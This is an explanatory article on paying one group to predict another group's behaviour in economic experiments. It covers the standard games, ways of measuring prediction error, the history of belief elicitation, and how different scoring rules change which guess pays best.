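# Incentivised cross-sample predictions: paying one group to guess how another group behaves

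## What does it mean to pay one group to predict another group's behaviour?

In an incentivised cross-sample prediction, people in one group guess how another group behaves and earn money if they come close. Behavioural economists and survey researchers use these guesses to measure what people believe about each other, for example whether men overestimate how generous women are. The method is part of a larger body of work on beliefs about other people. In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed 81 papers from two decades in which researchers asked people about the opinions, traits or conduct of others, with or without payment. The papers covered 434 such beliefs and more than a million observations.

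In the simplest version, a target group makes a real choice between two options, and the researchers record the share who chose each as the benchmark. A predictor group then reads a description of the choice and guesses the share. The researchers pay predictors for accuracy, either with an amount that rises as the guess gets nearer to the benchmark or with a fixed bonus for a guess within a set distance of it.

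An experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) is a typical example. The experimenter tossed a coin, showed participants a grid of coloured balls that gave a clue to the result, and paid them $1.25 each time they guessed the toss correctly. Another group, who had played the same game for a different amount, then estimated what percentage of those guesses were right. Anyone whose estimate was within two percentage points earned an extra 50 cents.

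### Why the benchmark is behaviour

Scoring predictors against what the target group says it would do is cheaper than scoring them against real choices, but less accurate, because people say they would behave better than they do. Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) measured this bias in *Inference from Biased Polls*. They gave some participants at the University of Arkansas eight real yes-or-no choices, including whether to donate a dollar to a children's hospital and whether to steal a dollar from another participant, and asked others only what they would do. Of those who were only asked, 75% said they would give to the hospital, while 62% of the people with a real choice gave. The more socially desirable a separate panel had rated an action, the more the people who were only asked overstated their willingness to do it.

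A predictor who knows these people perfectly would answer 62%. If predictions are scored against what people claim, that answer is 13 points too low and earns nothing, and the money goes to someone who believes the claims.

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found the same kind of split in moral decisions. Across two studies, real choices could contradict the ones people made in hypothetical scenarios. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers, give the general reason. Anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but being generous in a game with real money means giving some of it up. The benchmark therefore consists of things people did, though sharing ten dollars in an experiment doesn't prove that a person is generous at home.

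### What others do, think and approve of

People also hold beliefs about each other's opinions and standards, and these beliefs can differ from their beliefs about how others behave. A driver may expect most others to speed and also expect most to disapprove of it. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, call beliefs about what others do "empirical expectations" and beliefs about what others think people should do "normative expectations", and argue that both influence whether a person obeys a norm.

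Opinions have no benchmark apart from what people report. Bursztyn and Yang reasonably treat the reported opinion as the truth when they compute errors, but a predictor who guesses wrongly may have misjudged what the others think, or only what they would admit to thinking.

Approval is even harder to measure. Görges and Nosenzo, in *Measuring social norms in economics*, describe social norms as informal rules that embody beliefs about which actions people approve or disapprove of, so a benchmark for a norm has to come from what people think. In Bicchieri and Xiao's procedure, participants first state, without payment, which action they personally consider most appropriate. Guesses about those statements are then paid. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022), in *Measuring Norms*, examine the worry that people may give answers that make them look good in the unpaid step, as they may in any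 poll.

Another approach pays people to match the majority's judgement. In *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (2025), 75 participants rated other players' choices and earned money for naming the rating they thought most of their session would give. On a scale from 0 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), generous choices averaged 0.82 and selfish ones 0.26. These averages describe a shared standard, so finding out how many of the 75 would have acted selfishly themselves would require giving them the choice.

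### The five games

The choice being predicted usually comes from an economic game, a small exchange for money with fixed rules. Five games are common. In most of the original versions, a player can pick any amount, which is awkward to predict. Exley, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Believed gender differences in social preferences*, therefore cut each game down to two options, so predictors had to estimate only a single percentage. The typical results below come from Thielmann and colleagues' guide, and the point values from Exley and colleagues.

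In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to another player, who has no say. Dictators give away about 30% on average, and roughly a third give nothing. In the two-option version, the dictator chooses between splitting ten points equally and keeping them all.

The ultimatum game lets the second player reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. First players offer about 40% of the sum, and second players almost always reject offers below 10%. In the two-option version, the first player chooses between an equal split and a nine-to-one split that the second player may reject.

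In the trust game, also known as the investment game, one player sends money to another. The experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Senders typically send half of what they have and get back 37% of the tripled amount, which is slightly more than they sent. In the two-option version, the first player either keeps ten points or lets the second player decide whether to split twenty points equally or take them all.

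In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns ten points, and if both defect, each earns five. If only one defects, the defector earns fifteen and the cooperator earns none. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but about 47% of people cooperate.

The public goods game extends this problem to groups. Each member puts some money into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among everyone, including those who put in nothing. On average, members contribute around 40% of their money. Exley and colleagues used a two-person version in which giving up ten points leaves the giver two points worse off and the other player eight points better off.

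Individual studies can differ widely from these averages, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has ranged from 5% to 97%. For the dictator game, even the summaries conflict. According to the entry on economic games in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dictators divide the money equally most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with an average gift of 30%. In Exley and colleagues' data, 32% of students chose the equal split, compared with 60% of women and 46% of men in an online sample that played for smaller stakes. So a researcher has to take the benchmark from the people, rules and stakes that the predictors read about, not from a published average.

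### Separate samples, or one sample that guesses about itself

One way to draw the two groups is to use separate samples, so that the people who guess are not the people who chose. In *Gender differences in altruism*, Brañas-Garza, Capraro and Rascón-Ramírez (2016) recruited 986 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and made some of them dictators and the others receivers. The receivers guessed, for a reward, how much a dictator would give. Some receivers knew the dictator's gender and others did not.

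Guessers never predicted what their own dictator would give them. If they had, they might have bet on a small gift so that the bonus would compensate them if they received one.

In the other design, one sample both makes the choices and predicts them, with its subgroups guessing about each other. Exley and colleagues had 382 students and 400 online participants make choices in 14 scenarios, made up of seven games (the five above plus two variants of the dictator game) and a version of each in which a bystander decides for the players. The same people estimated what percentage of women, and what percentage of men, had chosen one of the two options. The researchers could then compare men's beliefs about women with women's beliefs about themselves, and each person's guess with their own choice.

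The drawback is that the two tasks may influence each other. Someone who has just defected may want to believe that most others did too, and guess accordingly. Exley and colleagues put the tasks in random order and paid for only one of them, picked by chance. Asking about women and then about men also encourages a comparison that participants might never have made otherwise. To check for this, the researchers ran a version that described people by several characteristics at once, so that sex didn't stand out. Participants still expected women and men to behave differently.

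A study can mix these designs. The predictors in Brownback and colleagues' study included 95 new recruits as well as people who had already made the choices or claims being predicted.

### Three ways to be wrong

In a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma, 30% of group A and 50% of group B cooperate. Predictors guess 45% for A and 55% for B.

The signed error is the guess minus the benchmark. It is +15 for A and +5 for B, so the predictors overestimate cooperation in both groups. The absolute error is the size of the miss regardless of direction, here 15 and 5, or 10 on average. The gap error is the predicted difference between the groups minus the actual difference. The predictors correctly expect B to cooperate more than A, but by 10 points instead of the actual 20, so the gap error is −10.

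The gap error equals the signed error for B minus the signed error for A, so an error that is the same for both groups cancels out. Two more imaginary sets of predictors show this.

| | Guess for A | Guess for B | Signed errors | Average absolute error | Guessed gap | Gap error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 30 | 50 | | | 20 | |
| Original predictors | 45 | 55 | +15, +5 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
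| Optimists | 50 | 70 | +20, +20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Cautious predictors | 38 | 42 | +8, −8 | 8 | 4 | −16 |

The optimists' predictions are furthest from the truth for each group, but they get the difference between the groups exactly right. The cautious predictors have the smallest average error but miss the difference almost entirely. Someone deciding whether to trust a member of group A needs an accurate estimate of that group's level, and would do best with the cautious predictors, who are off by 8 points for group A, compared with 15 for the original predictors. A researcher who wants to know whether people hold an exaggerated stereotype of B compared with A needs the gap between the groups.

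If a participant's guess for each group can be off by as much as *e* points, the gap between the two guesses can be off by 2*e*. The usual bonus rewards accurate guesses about each group, not about the gap. Exley and colleagues, for example, paid for any seven-point range that contained the true percentage. If men and women behaved identically, a participant could choose one range that ended at the true percentage and another that started there, earn money on both, and still report a difference of seven points.

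Predictors can be judged by their average guess or by their individual guesses, and the two can give different results. Suppose five people guess at group A's 30% and answer 5, 10, 30, 45 and 60. Their average is 30, but their individual guesses miss by 18 points on average. Five others answer 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42. Their average is 10 points too high, and their individual guesses also miss by 10 points on average. The first five therefore have the more accurate average, even though their individual guesses are less accurate overall. Errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel in an average, so the average guess is never further from the truth than the individual guesses are on average, and it is often much closer.

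Researchers can analyse a group's combined prediction separately from its members' individual performance. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), 500 lay people forecast the results of public goods games and could earn up to 50 cents per prediction for accuracy. Twelve others made fewer than ten predictions each. The researchers included them in the crowd estimate but excluded them from the analysis of individual performance.

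In Brañas-Garza and colleagues' experiment, dictators gave an average of 2.74 on a scale of 0 to 10, and receivers who knew nothing about the dictator came close, guessing 2.80 on average. But among receivers who knew the dictator's sex, the most common guess was zero for a man and half for a woman. Their average guess was about right for men and too high for women. No participant guessed about both a man and a woman, so the gap is between groups of guessers, and we can't tell how many individuals held an exaggerated view of the difference between the sexes.

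Bursztyn and Yang count a person's belief as correct if it lies within half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) of the truth. By that standard, more than half of the respondents were right for only 20% of the beliefs in their review. The errors also tended to fall on one side of the truth, so averaging more beliefs wouldn't remove them. If the errors had fallen evenly on both sides, the average could have been accurate even with so few individuals right.

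## Where did the method come from?

Weather forecasters debated how to score predictions long before economists paid for them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described how a forecaster can end up "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will do. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except their real opinion.

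Brier's score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 30% chance, and it rains. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, so the forecaster missed by 0.3 on each. The score is the sum of the squared misses, 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Averaged over many forecasts, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. Saying "no rain" every time would have been right seven times out of ten but scored 0.60.

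The bureau tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Some people complained, and Brier thought they had either misunderstood the method or disliked finding out how rarely anyone could predict rain with confidence.

Brier's scheme involved no money. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, trace economists' practice of paying for beliefs to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure how strongly people believe something by offering them bets on it. The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the general theory in a paper published in 1971. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated belief and the true outcome into a payment. Savage described "proper" scoring rules, under which an honest answer earns the most on average, and credited Brier with the earliest known reference to them.

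Savage had doubts about using these rules in practice, which Sono (2006) quotes at length in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the last section of Savage's paper. Large stakes make experts think harder, but they also give risk-averse experts a reason to misreport their beliefs. Savage hoped that "small, or even purely symbolic" payments would be enough. He also saw a problem with forecasts that affect what happens next. If an oil company drills only where its geologist is hopeful, nobody can score the forecasts for the rejected sites, because what lay under them is never discovered. And he doubted that pollsters could pay passing respondents according to how their predictions turned out.

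Cross-sample predictions mostly avoid the geologist's problem, because the target group makes its choices whatever the predictors think of it.

### Guessing how common a choice is

The idea of asking people to predict other people's behaviour came from social psychology rather than weather forecasting. From the 1970s, social psychologists had participants make a choice and then estimate how many others would choose the same, without paying them for accuracy. In 1977, for example, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee published a study of how people behave, and how they assume others will behave, in a commons dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by taking more but everyone loses if all do. This research made the false consensus effect famous: people who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't.

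The psychologists could check their participants' estimates against the choices the participants had made. But unpaid participants lose nothing by giving a flattering or careless estimate, and economists wondered how much of the false consensus effect would remain if participants were paid for accuracy. Engelmann and Strobel answered in the title of a 2000 paper, *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*.

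### Why theorists wanted beliefs as data

Economists had their own reason to ask what people expect of each other. A choice depends on both what someone wants and what they think others will do, and the two often can't be separated by looking at the choice alone. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) shows this with the ultimatum game. Proposers often offer an even split, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

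A ten-dollar version might have two kinds of proposer. One wants as much money as possible. The other cares equally about both players' earnings and tries to maximise their product. Each may hold any of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. The table gives the best offer in each case.

| Belief about the responder | Proposer who wants money | Proposer who wants fairness |
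|---|---|---|
| Accepts $0 half the time, and $5 always | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Never accepts $0, always accepts $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Never accepts $0, is certain to accept only at $10 | $5.00 | $6.67 |

A proposer who wants to earn the most money and holds the first belief expects an offer of $2.50 to succeed 75% of the time. That offer is worth about $5.63 on average, more than the sure $5 from an even split. A proposer with the second belief expects the same offer to succeed only a third of the time, so the even split is better.

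Four of the six proposers offer exactly half, and two of those four care only about their own money. Asking the four what they expect would reveal the motives of two of them. A proposer who offers half while holding the first belief must care about fairness, and one who offers half while holding the third must care only about money. The other two share the middle belief, so their answers would not show which of them cares about fairness.

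Economists usually avoided this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which is known as rational expectations. Manski finds this assumption hard to believe. Even labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so a teenager deciding about college is unlikely to know the answer.

Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, explain why unobserved expectations make theories hard to test. To test a theory that depends on what people expect, researchers have to estimate those expectations themselves. If the theory then fits the data worse than a rival that uses only what researchers can observe, the theory or the estimate may be wrong. In a laboratory, the experimenter can ask the participants what they expect.

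### The first paid guesses

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested a theory of how people learn from each other. In the theory, each person acts on a private piece of information, sees a summary of what everybody did, and acts again. This repeats until the group has pooled everything its members know. Participants tried to judge a hidden fact correctly, and other people's behaviour mattered only as evidence about it.

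*Value Orientations, Expectations and Voluntary Contributions in Public Goods* (Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram, 1996) had participants guess each other's behaviour in a public goods game with a threshold. Each player either contributes or doesn't, and the group gets the benefit only if enough people contribute. Expectations matter a great deal in this game because, if the group needs three contributors, a selfish player gains by contributing only when exactly two others do, while a generous player may contribute anyway. The study therefore measured how much each person cared about others separately from what that person expected others to do, with rewards designed so that honest answers paid best.

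In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had pairs of players choose Red or Green 60 times in a game where one player's gain was the other's loss. Before each move, players stated how likely they thought each of the opponent's moves was, and they were paid for these predictions according to a version of Brier's score.

Earlier researchers had calculated players' beliefs from the record of play. If an opponent has played Red, Red and then Green, one common method, fictitious play, counts all past rounds equally and gives Red a 67% chance. Another, named after the economist Cournot, assumes that the opponent will repeat the last move, and gives Red no chance. A general formula covers both by giving each round a fraction of the weight of the round after it. With a fraction of one half, the chance of Red is 0.75/1.75, or 43%. The same three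 moves can therefore produce very different estimates, and nobody knew which, if any, matched what the players believed.

Stated beliefs explained the players' moves much better than any calculated beliefs. According to Schotter and Trevino, players chose the best move given their stated belief about 75% of the time, nearly twice as often as they chose the best move given any calculated belief. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter also compared a model built on stated beliefs with two rival theories of learning. The stated-belief model was far better at predicting what players did and how their behaviour changed from round to round. In 2004, Manski knew of no other published work that had used stated probabilities to estimate a model of people's choices.

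The theorists cared mainly about whether beliefs explained choices, and a player can act sensibly on a belief that is badly wrong. Accuracy became the main question when researchers asked one group to guess another group's choices.

### From players to observers

Asking players to predict each other's moves can change how they play. Schotter and Trevino point out that some players might never have thought about their opponent's next move if the experimenter hadn't asked. In an early study of this effect, *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* (2000), Croson found that players who first guessed what others would do were more likely to make the selfish choice that game theory predicts. If players are also paid for their guesses, they may play predictably to make guessing easier.

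An observer who only guesses avoids both problems. In 2009 Palfrey and Wang showed new participants the record of Nyarko and Schotter's games. Each observer saw a pair's first five rounds, then predicted one player's moves in rounds six to ten, one round at a time, for money. The observers and the players were separate groups, and the players had finished years before. Observers paid by proper scoring rules predicted better than the players had. Schotter and Trevino note that the players had to play and predict at once, which may be part of the reason.

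These observers were still predicting one person's next move, and a single move is a poor check on a probability. If an observer puts the chance of Red at 70% and the player chooses Green, the observer may have been wrong or just unlucky. A guess about the share of a group that chooses Red is easier to judge because the actual share is known. In 2002, Huck and Weizsäcker had compared participants' average beliefs with how often people actually made each choice. They found that the beliefs were too conservative, an error close to what later researchers describe as shrinkage toward the middle.

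### Why economists distrusted surveys

While laboratory economists were learning to pay people for stating their beliefs, most of their colleagues would not collect beliefs in surveys. Manski describes a near-prohibition, based on the view that only what people do counts as evidence, not what they say. He found little research behind this view. In 1946 Fritz Machlup criticised economists who interviewed businessmen about the costs and revenues they expected. In the same decade, the Federal Reserve began funding a yearly survey in which households described in words how they expected their finances to go. A committee reported in 1955 that such answers had doubtful value for prediction, apart from people's stated plans to buy things. In 1964 Thomas Juster also reached largely negative conclusions, and academic economists gave up on expectations data of every kind.

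Manski thinks their conclusion was too broad, because the failures concerned verbal answers. Two people who both say that losing their job is "fairly likely" may have very different chances in mind. A percentage means nearly the same thing to both of them, and a researcher can compare it with how often people do lose their jobs.

In 1966 Juster offered people eleven answers to a question about buying a car, from practically no chance (1 in 100) to practically certain (99 in 100). These answers predicted purchases better than yes or no did, since someone with a 40% chance of buying and someone with no chance both answer "no". Some market researchers took up the idea, but economists mostly ignored it for another 25 years. When Manski began collecting such data in the early 1990s, people answered as readily as they answered ordinary attitude questions and used the whole scale, usually rounding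 to the nearest five. Sceptics had told him that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100.

One way of checking these answers closely resembles a cross-sample prediction. In 1994 Dominitz and Manski asked 1,036 American workers and job-seekers for the percent chance that someone would burgle their home in the next year. A year later, a new sample of 1,024 reported whether this had happened to them. Men had put the chance at 16% on average and women at 17%, but the actual rates were 5% and 3%, so they overestimated by 11 and 14 percentage points. For health insurance, the two samples' figures nearly matched. But the respondents were predicting events in their own lives, not another group's behaviour, and they were not paid for accuracy.

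Schotter and Trevino say surveys rarely use scoring rules to reward accurate predictions partly because the events may be years away. In one large American survey, 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before the age of 20 at about 20% on average, when the historical rate was 0.4%. The researchers would have had to wait up to five years to score those answers, and they could not have paid the teenagers who died.

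### Out of the laboratory

Questions about what other people do or think involve no such wait. Researchers can measure the target group before the predictors start, and online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk let them send each predictor a bonus afterwards. This largely answers Savage's doubt about paying people who take part in a survey only once.

Researchers could now ask about groups that no single laboratory could bring together. In 2016 Dorrough and Glöckner published an experiment in which people in six countries played a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own and the other nations, and also reported how much cooperation they expected. Such designs let researchers compare, for example, a Japanese participant's guess about Americans with what Americans did.

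Other researchers ran experiments and asked people to predict the results. DellaVigna and Pope, for instance, had academics and members of the public forecast the results of an experiment with 18 treatments.

Researchers have also paid survey respondents to guess the views of their fellow citizens. In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott rewarded men for accurately guessing how many others in the room supported women working outside the home. They checked the guesses against the other men's own unpaid answers, a kind of evidence economists had long distrusted.

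## Which payment rules reward an honest guess?

Predictors are rarely certain of the benchmark. Someone guessing how many members of a target group cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma may think several answers are possible but can report only one. Which answer has the highest expected payment depends on the payment rule.

A predictor might think the share is 20% with probability 0.45, 50% with probability 0.35 and 80% with probability 0.20. She could honestly answer 20%, the most likely share (the mode of her belief); 50%, because she thinks the share is probably at least that high and probably no higher (the median); or 42.5%, the probability-weighted average (the mean). Three common payment rules each make a different one of these answers the most profitable.

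### One belief, three best answers

Call the guess *r* and the benchmark *x*. A quadratic rule pays

*a* − *b*(*r* − *x*)²

where *a* is the payment for a perfect guess and *b* sets how quickly the payment falls. Doubling the miss quadruples the deduction.

To find the best guess, let *m* be the mean of the predictor's belief and split the miss into two parts, (*r* − *m*) and (*m* − *x*). The squared miss is then (*r* − *m*)² + 2(*r* − *m*)(*m* − *x*) + (*m* − *x*)². The middle term averages out to zero, because *x* is equal to *m* on average. The last term averages out to the variance of the belief, *V*, which measures how unsure the predictor is. The expected payment is therefore

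*a* − *b*(*r* − *m*)² − *bV*

The guess doesn't affect *V*, so the predictor does best by setting *r* equal to *m*, which here is 0.45 × 20 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.20 × 80 = 42.5. She is certain that the true share isn't 42.5%, but this guess protects her from the large misses that cost the most.

A linear rule pays *a* − *b*|*r* − *x*|, where *r* is the guess and *x* is the true share, so each point of error reduces the payment by the same amount. Suppose a guesser thinks the share is 20% with probability 0.45, and either 50% or 80% with a combined probability of 0.55. Raising her guess from 42.5 to 43.5 is more likely to bring her closer to the truth than further away, so it raises her expected payment. The same is true of each increase until she reaches 50. Above 50, she gets closer only if the share is 80%, so she should stop at 50, the median.

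An interval bonus pays a fixed sum if the guess is within *d* points of the benchmark, and nothing otherwise. The guesser should therefore choose the guess *r* for which the benchmark is most likely to lie between *r* − *d* and *r* + *d*. If *d* is 5, a guess of 20 wins with probability 0.45, a guess of 50 wins with probability 0.35, and a guess of 42.5 never wins. Any guess from 15 to 25 does as well as 20.

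The table shows her average earnings for each answer when the maximum payment is $20. The quadratic rule deducts 0.2 cents per squared point of error, and the linear rule deducts 20 cents per point.

| Guess | Quadratic rule | Linear rule | Bonus for being within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $17.93 | $15.50 | $9.00 |
| 42.5 | $18.94 | $15.95 | $0 |
| 50 | $18.83 | $16.10 | $7.00 |

If the benchmark is 30%, her signed error is −10 under the interval bonus, +12.5 under the quadratic rule and +20 under the linear rule. Her belief is the same in all three cases, but a researcher using the interval bonus would report that she underestimates cooperation, while researchers using the other two rules would report that she overestimates it.

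Most real beliefs are probably smoother than this one. When a belief has a single peak and falls away equally on both sides, the three rules produce the same answer. They give different answers when the belief is lopsided, as it often will be near the ends of the scale. If someone thinks that about 5% of people would steal, but that it might be as many as 30%, the mean of their belief is well above 5%. Predictors with this belief would therefore guess higher under a quadratic rule than under a narrow interval bonus, and the difference would look like shrinkage toward the middle.

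Under an interval bonus, the best guess also depends on the width of the interval. If the bonus covers 15 points on each side instead of 5, the best guess in the example moves from about 20 to 35, because a window around 35 includes both 20 and 50 and wins with probability 0.80. With a bonus for being within five points, nobody has a reason to answer 0, because half of a window centred on 0 covers impossible negative percentages, whereas a guess of 5 covers everything from 0 to 10. For rare behaviour, the rule can therefore push guesses up by up to *d* points.

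A single guess doesn't show how sure the predictor is. Healy (2026) explains in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes, that a payment rule can elicit the mean, median or mode of a belief with one answer, but not its variance. A predictor who knows that the share is 50% and one who has no idea may give the same answer. To address this, *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019) proposes asking for several guesses under lopsided linear rules. If guessing too low costs nine times as much per point as guessing too high, the best answer is the number that the predictor thinks has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the benchmark, which is 80 in the example. In a laboratory test, this method was faster than asking for the probability of each of several fixed ranges and produced less overconfident beliefs. But participants who knew little about a topic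 were more accurate when they had the fixed ranges to guide them.

### The whole group or one person

A researcher can ask how likely it is that one randomly drawn member of the target group cooperated, instead of asking what share of the group did. Healy points out that the two questions involve different kinds of belief. A belief about the share is spread over every percentage from 0 to 100, while a belief about one person's choice is a single probability. That probability equals the mean of the belief about the share, which is 42.5% for the predictor in the example.

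If her guess is scored against one person's choice, with 100 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, 42.5 is still her best answer under the quadratic rule. The linear rule no longer works, because it pays most for answering 0 if she thinks cooperation is less likely than not, and 100 if she thinks it is more likely. An interval bonus has the same fault, since only guesses close to 0 or 100 can win.

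Scoring against one person also adds luck to the payment. If a predictor knows that exactly half the group cooperated, the quadratic rule in the table pays $20 when the benchmark is the group's share but only $15 when it is one person's choice, because a single choice is always 50 points away from the right answer. Predictors therefore gain less from knowing the group well, so it is usually better to base the payment on the group's share.

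### Risk, and paying in lottery tickets

The case for the quadratic rule assumed that predictors care only about their average payment. Many people will accept a slightly lower average for a steadier payment, and under this rule they can get one by misreporting their guess.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a randomly drawn person cooperated. Under the rule in the table, an honest answer pays $19.20 if that person cooperated and $7.20 if not. Answering 74% pays $18.65 or $9.05. This lowers the average payment by about seven cents but raises the lower payment by $1.85. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment does best by answering 74%.

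Schotter and Trevino give the general formula, which a team led by Theo Offerman published in 2009. For people who weigh probabilities at face value, it comes to

*r* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*k*)

where *p* is the true belief and *k* is how much more an extra dollar is worth to the predictor if the event doesn't happen than if it does. Someone who is indifferent to risk has a *k* of 1 and reports *p*. A risk-averse person who thinks the event likely has a *k* above 1, because the payment is lower when the event fails, and so reports less than *p*. If the event is unlikely, the same person reports more than *p*. Both errors run toward 50.

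The distortion is smaller when people guess a whole group's share. With the three-way belief in the example, the same person with square-root utility should answer 42.8 instead of 42.5. The possible payments for these guesses are much closer together, so there is little risk to avoid.

Offerman's team paid participants under a quadratic rule for reporting probabilities they already knew, measured how far the reports strayed from those probabilities, and used the results to correct later answers. A more popular approach is to pay in chances of winning a prize instead of money, an idea that Schotter and Trevino trace to a 1961 paper by Smith. Hossain and Okui turned it into the binarized scoring rule in 2013.

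After the predictor guesses, the experimenter divides the squared error by 10,000, its maximum on a 100-point scale, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The predictor wins a fixed prize if the number is larger than the result, so the chance of winning is 1 − (*r* − *x*)²/10,000. Because only two payments are possible, the predictor does best by making the larger one as likely as possible, whatever their attitude to risk. The mathematics is otherwise the same as for the quadratic rule. In the example, a guess of 42.5 gives the best chance of winning, 94.7%.

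Hossain and Okui found that the binarized rule performed better than the quadratic one when the same participants used both. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when each participant used only one.

The interval bonus doesn't need this fix because it already has only two possible payments. Eyting and Schmidt note that attitudes to risk don't affect it.

### Choosing between a bet and a lottery

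The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure rewards honesty without penalising misses. Its inventors designed it to measure how much people would pay for things, and later researchers adapted it to probabilities.

The predictor states a number *R* between 0 and 100 for the chance that a randomly drawn person cooperated. The experimenter then draws a random number *t* between 0 and 100. If *t* is at most *R*, the predictor wins a prize, say $8, only if the person cooperated. If *t* is higher than *R*, the predictor gets a lottery ticket with a *t*% chance of winning the same $8.

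Someone who believes the chance is 40% but says 60 will regret it when *t* is 50, because she gets a bet she thinks wins 40% of the time instead of a 50% ticket. If she says 25 and *t* is 30, she gets a 30% ticket instead of the bet she prefers. Only an answer of 40 always gives her the option she prefers. If she believes the probability is *p* and reports *R*, both written as fractions, her overall chance of winning is *Rp* + (1 − *R*²)/2, which is highest when *R* = *p*.

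Healy's *Explaining the BDM* recommends showing the same procedure as a price list. Each of 100 rows offers a choice between the bet and a lottery ticket, with the ticket's chance of winning rising from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The participant says at which row to switch from the bet to the ticket, and the experimenter draws one row to pay out. Anyone who wants the better option in each row does best to answer honestly. The binarized rule is harder to follow, because participants have to combine their own belief with the stated odds into one overall chance to see that it favours honesty. But misreporting reduces the chance of winning only half as much under the price list, so participants have less reason to be careful.

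A list can also elicit the median guess about a group's share. Each row offers a choice between a bet that pays $8 if the share is at least the row's number and a ticket with a 50% chance of $8. The predictor in the example should choose the bet up to row 50, where she thinks it wins with probability 0.55, and the ticket from row 51, where the bet's probability drops to 0.20.

### Why the closest guess shouldn't win

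A single prize for the best predictor is cheap and easy to explain. But to win, a predictor has to think about the other predictors as well as the target group. Suppose the predictor in the example has one rival. If she expects the rival to say 20, her best answer is anything from 21 to 79, which wins if the share is 50% or 80%. If she expects the rival to say 50, her best answer is something below 50, and 49 is as likely to win as 20. Her answer reveals little about her belief, because it changes with what she expects the rival to say even when her belief stays the same.

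*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a single event. One forecaster thinks it has an 80% chance and another thinks 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she considers 80% likely. Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions, interviewed the winner of its 2017 contest to predict the American college basketball tournament. He said he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

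Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can give every forecaster a strict incentive to be honest only if it picks its winner partly by chance. They propose a lottery in which each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize, and that chance rises or falls with the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others. With the 80% and 90% forecasters and a quadratic score, the 90% forecaster has a 51.5% chance of the prize if the event happens, and the 80% forecaster has a 58.5% chance if it doesn't. Each forecaster does best by being honest, but the less accurate one often wins. Holding a separate lottery for each of many unrelated events, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most, makes it nearly certain that the best forecaster gets it.

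### What people do when they see the odds

A payment rule that rewards honesty in theory may not produce honest answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on University of Pittsburgh students by asking them for a probability they already knew.

The students saw two urns, one red and one blue, and read the chance that the experimenter would pick the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then stated how likely it was that the experimenter had picked red, so the right answer was on the screen. Each student did this ten times. All of them could win $8 and read that an accurate answer gave them the best chance of winning it. About 60 students took part in each version, and the versions differed in how much students learned about the payment.

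| What the students saw | False answers overall | False answers when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact odds of winning for every answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact odds and a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only the advice that accuracy paid best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing students the odds roughly doubled the rate of false answers. Most of the additional false answers fell between the true chance and 50%, and false answers were off by about 17 percentage points on average. In another version, students started with only the advice and learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

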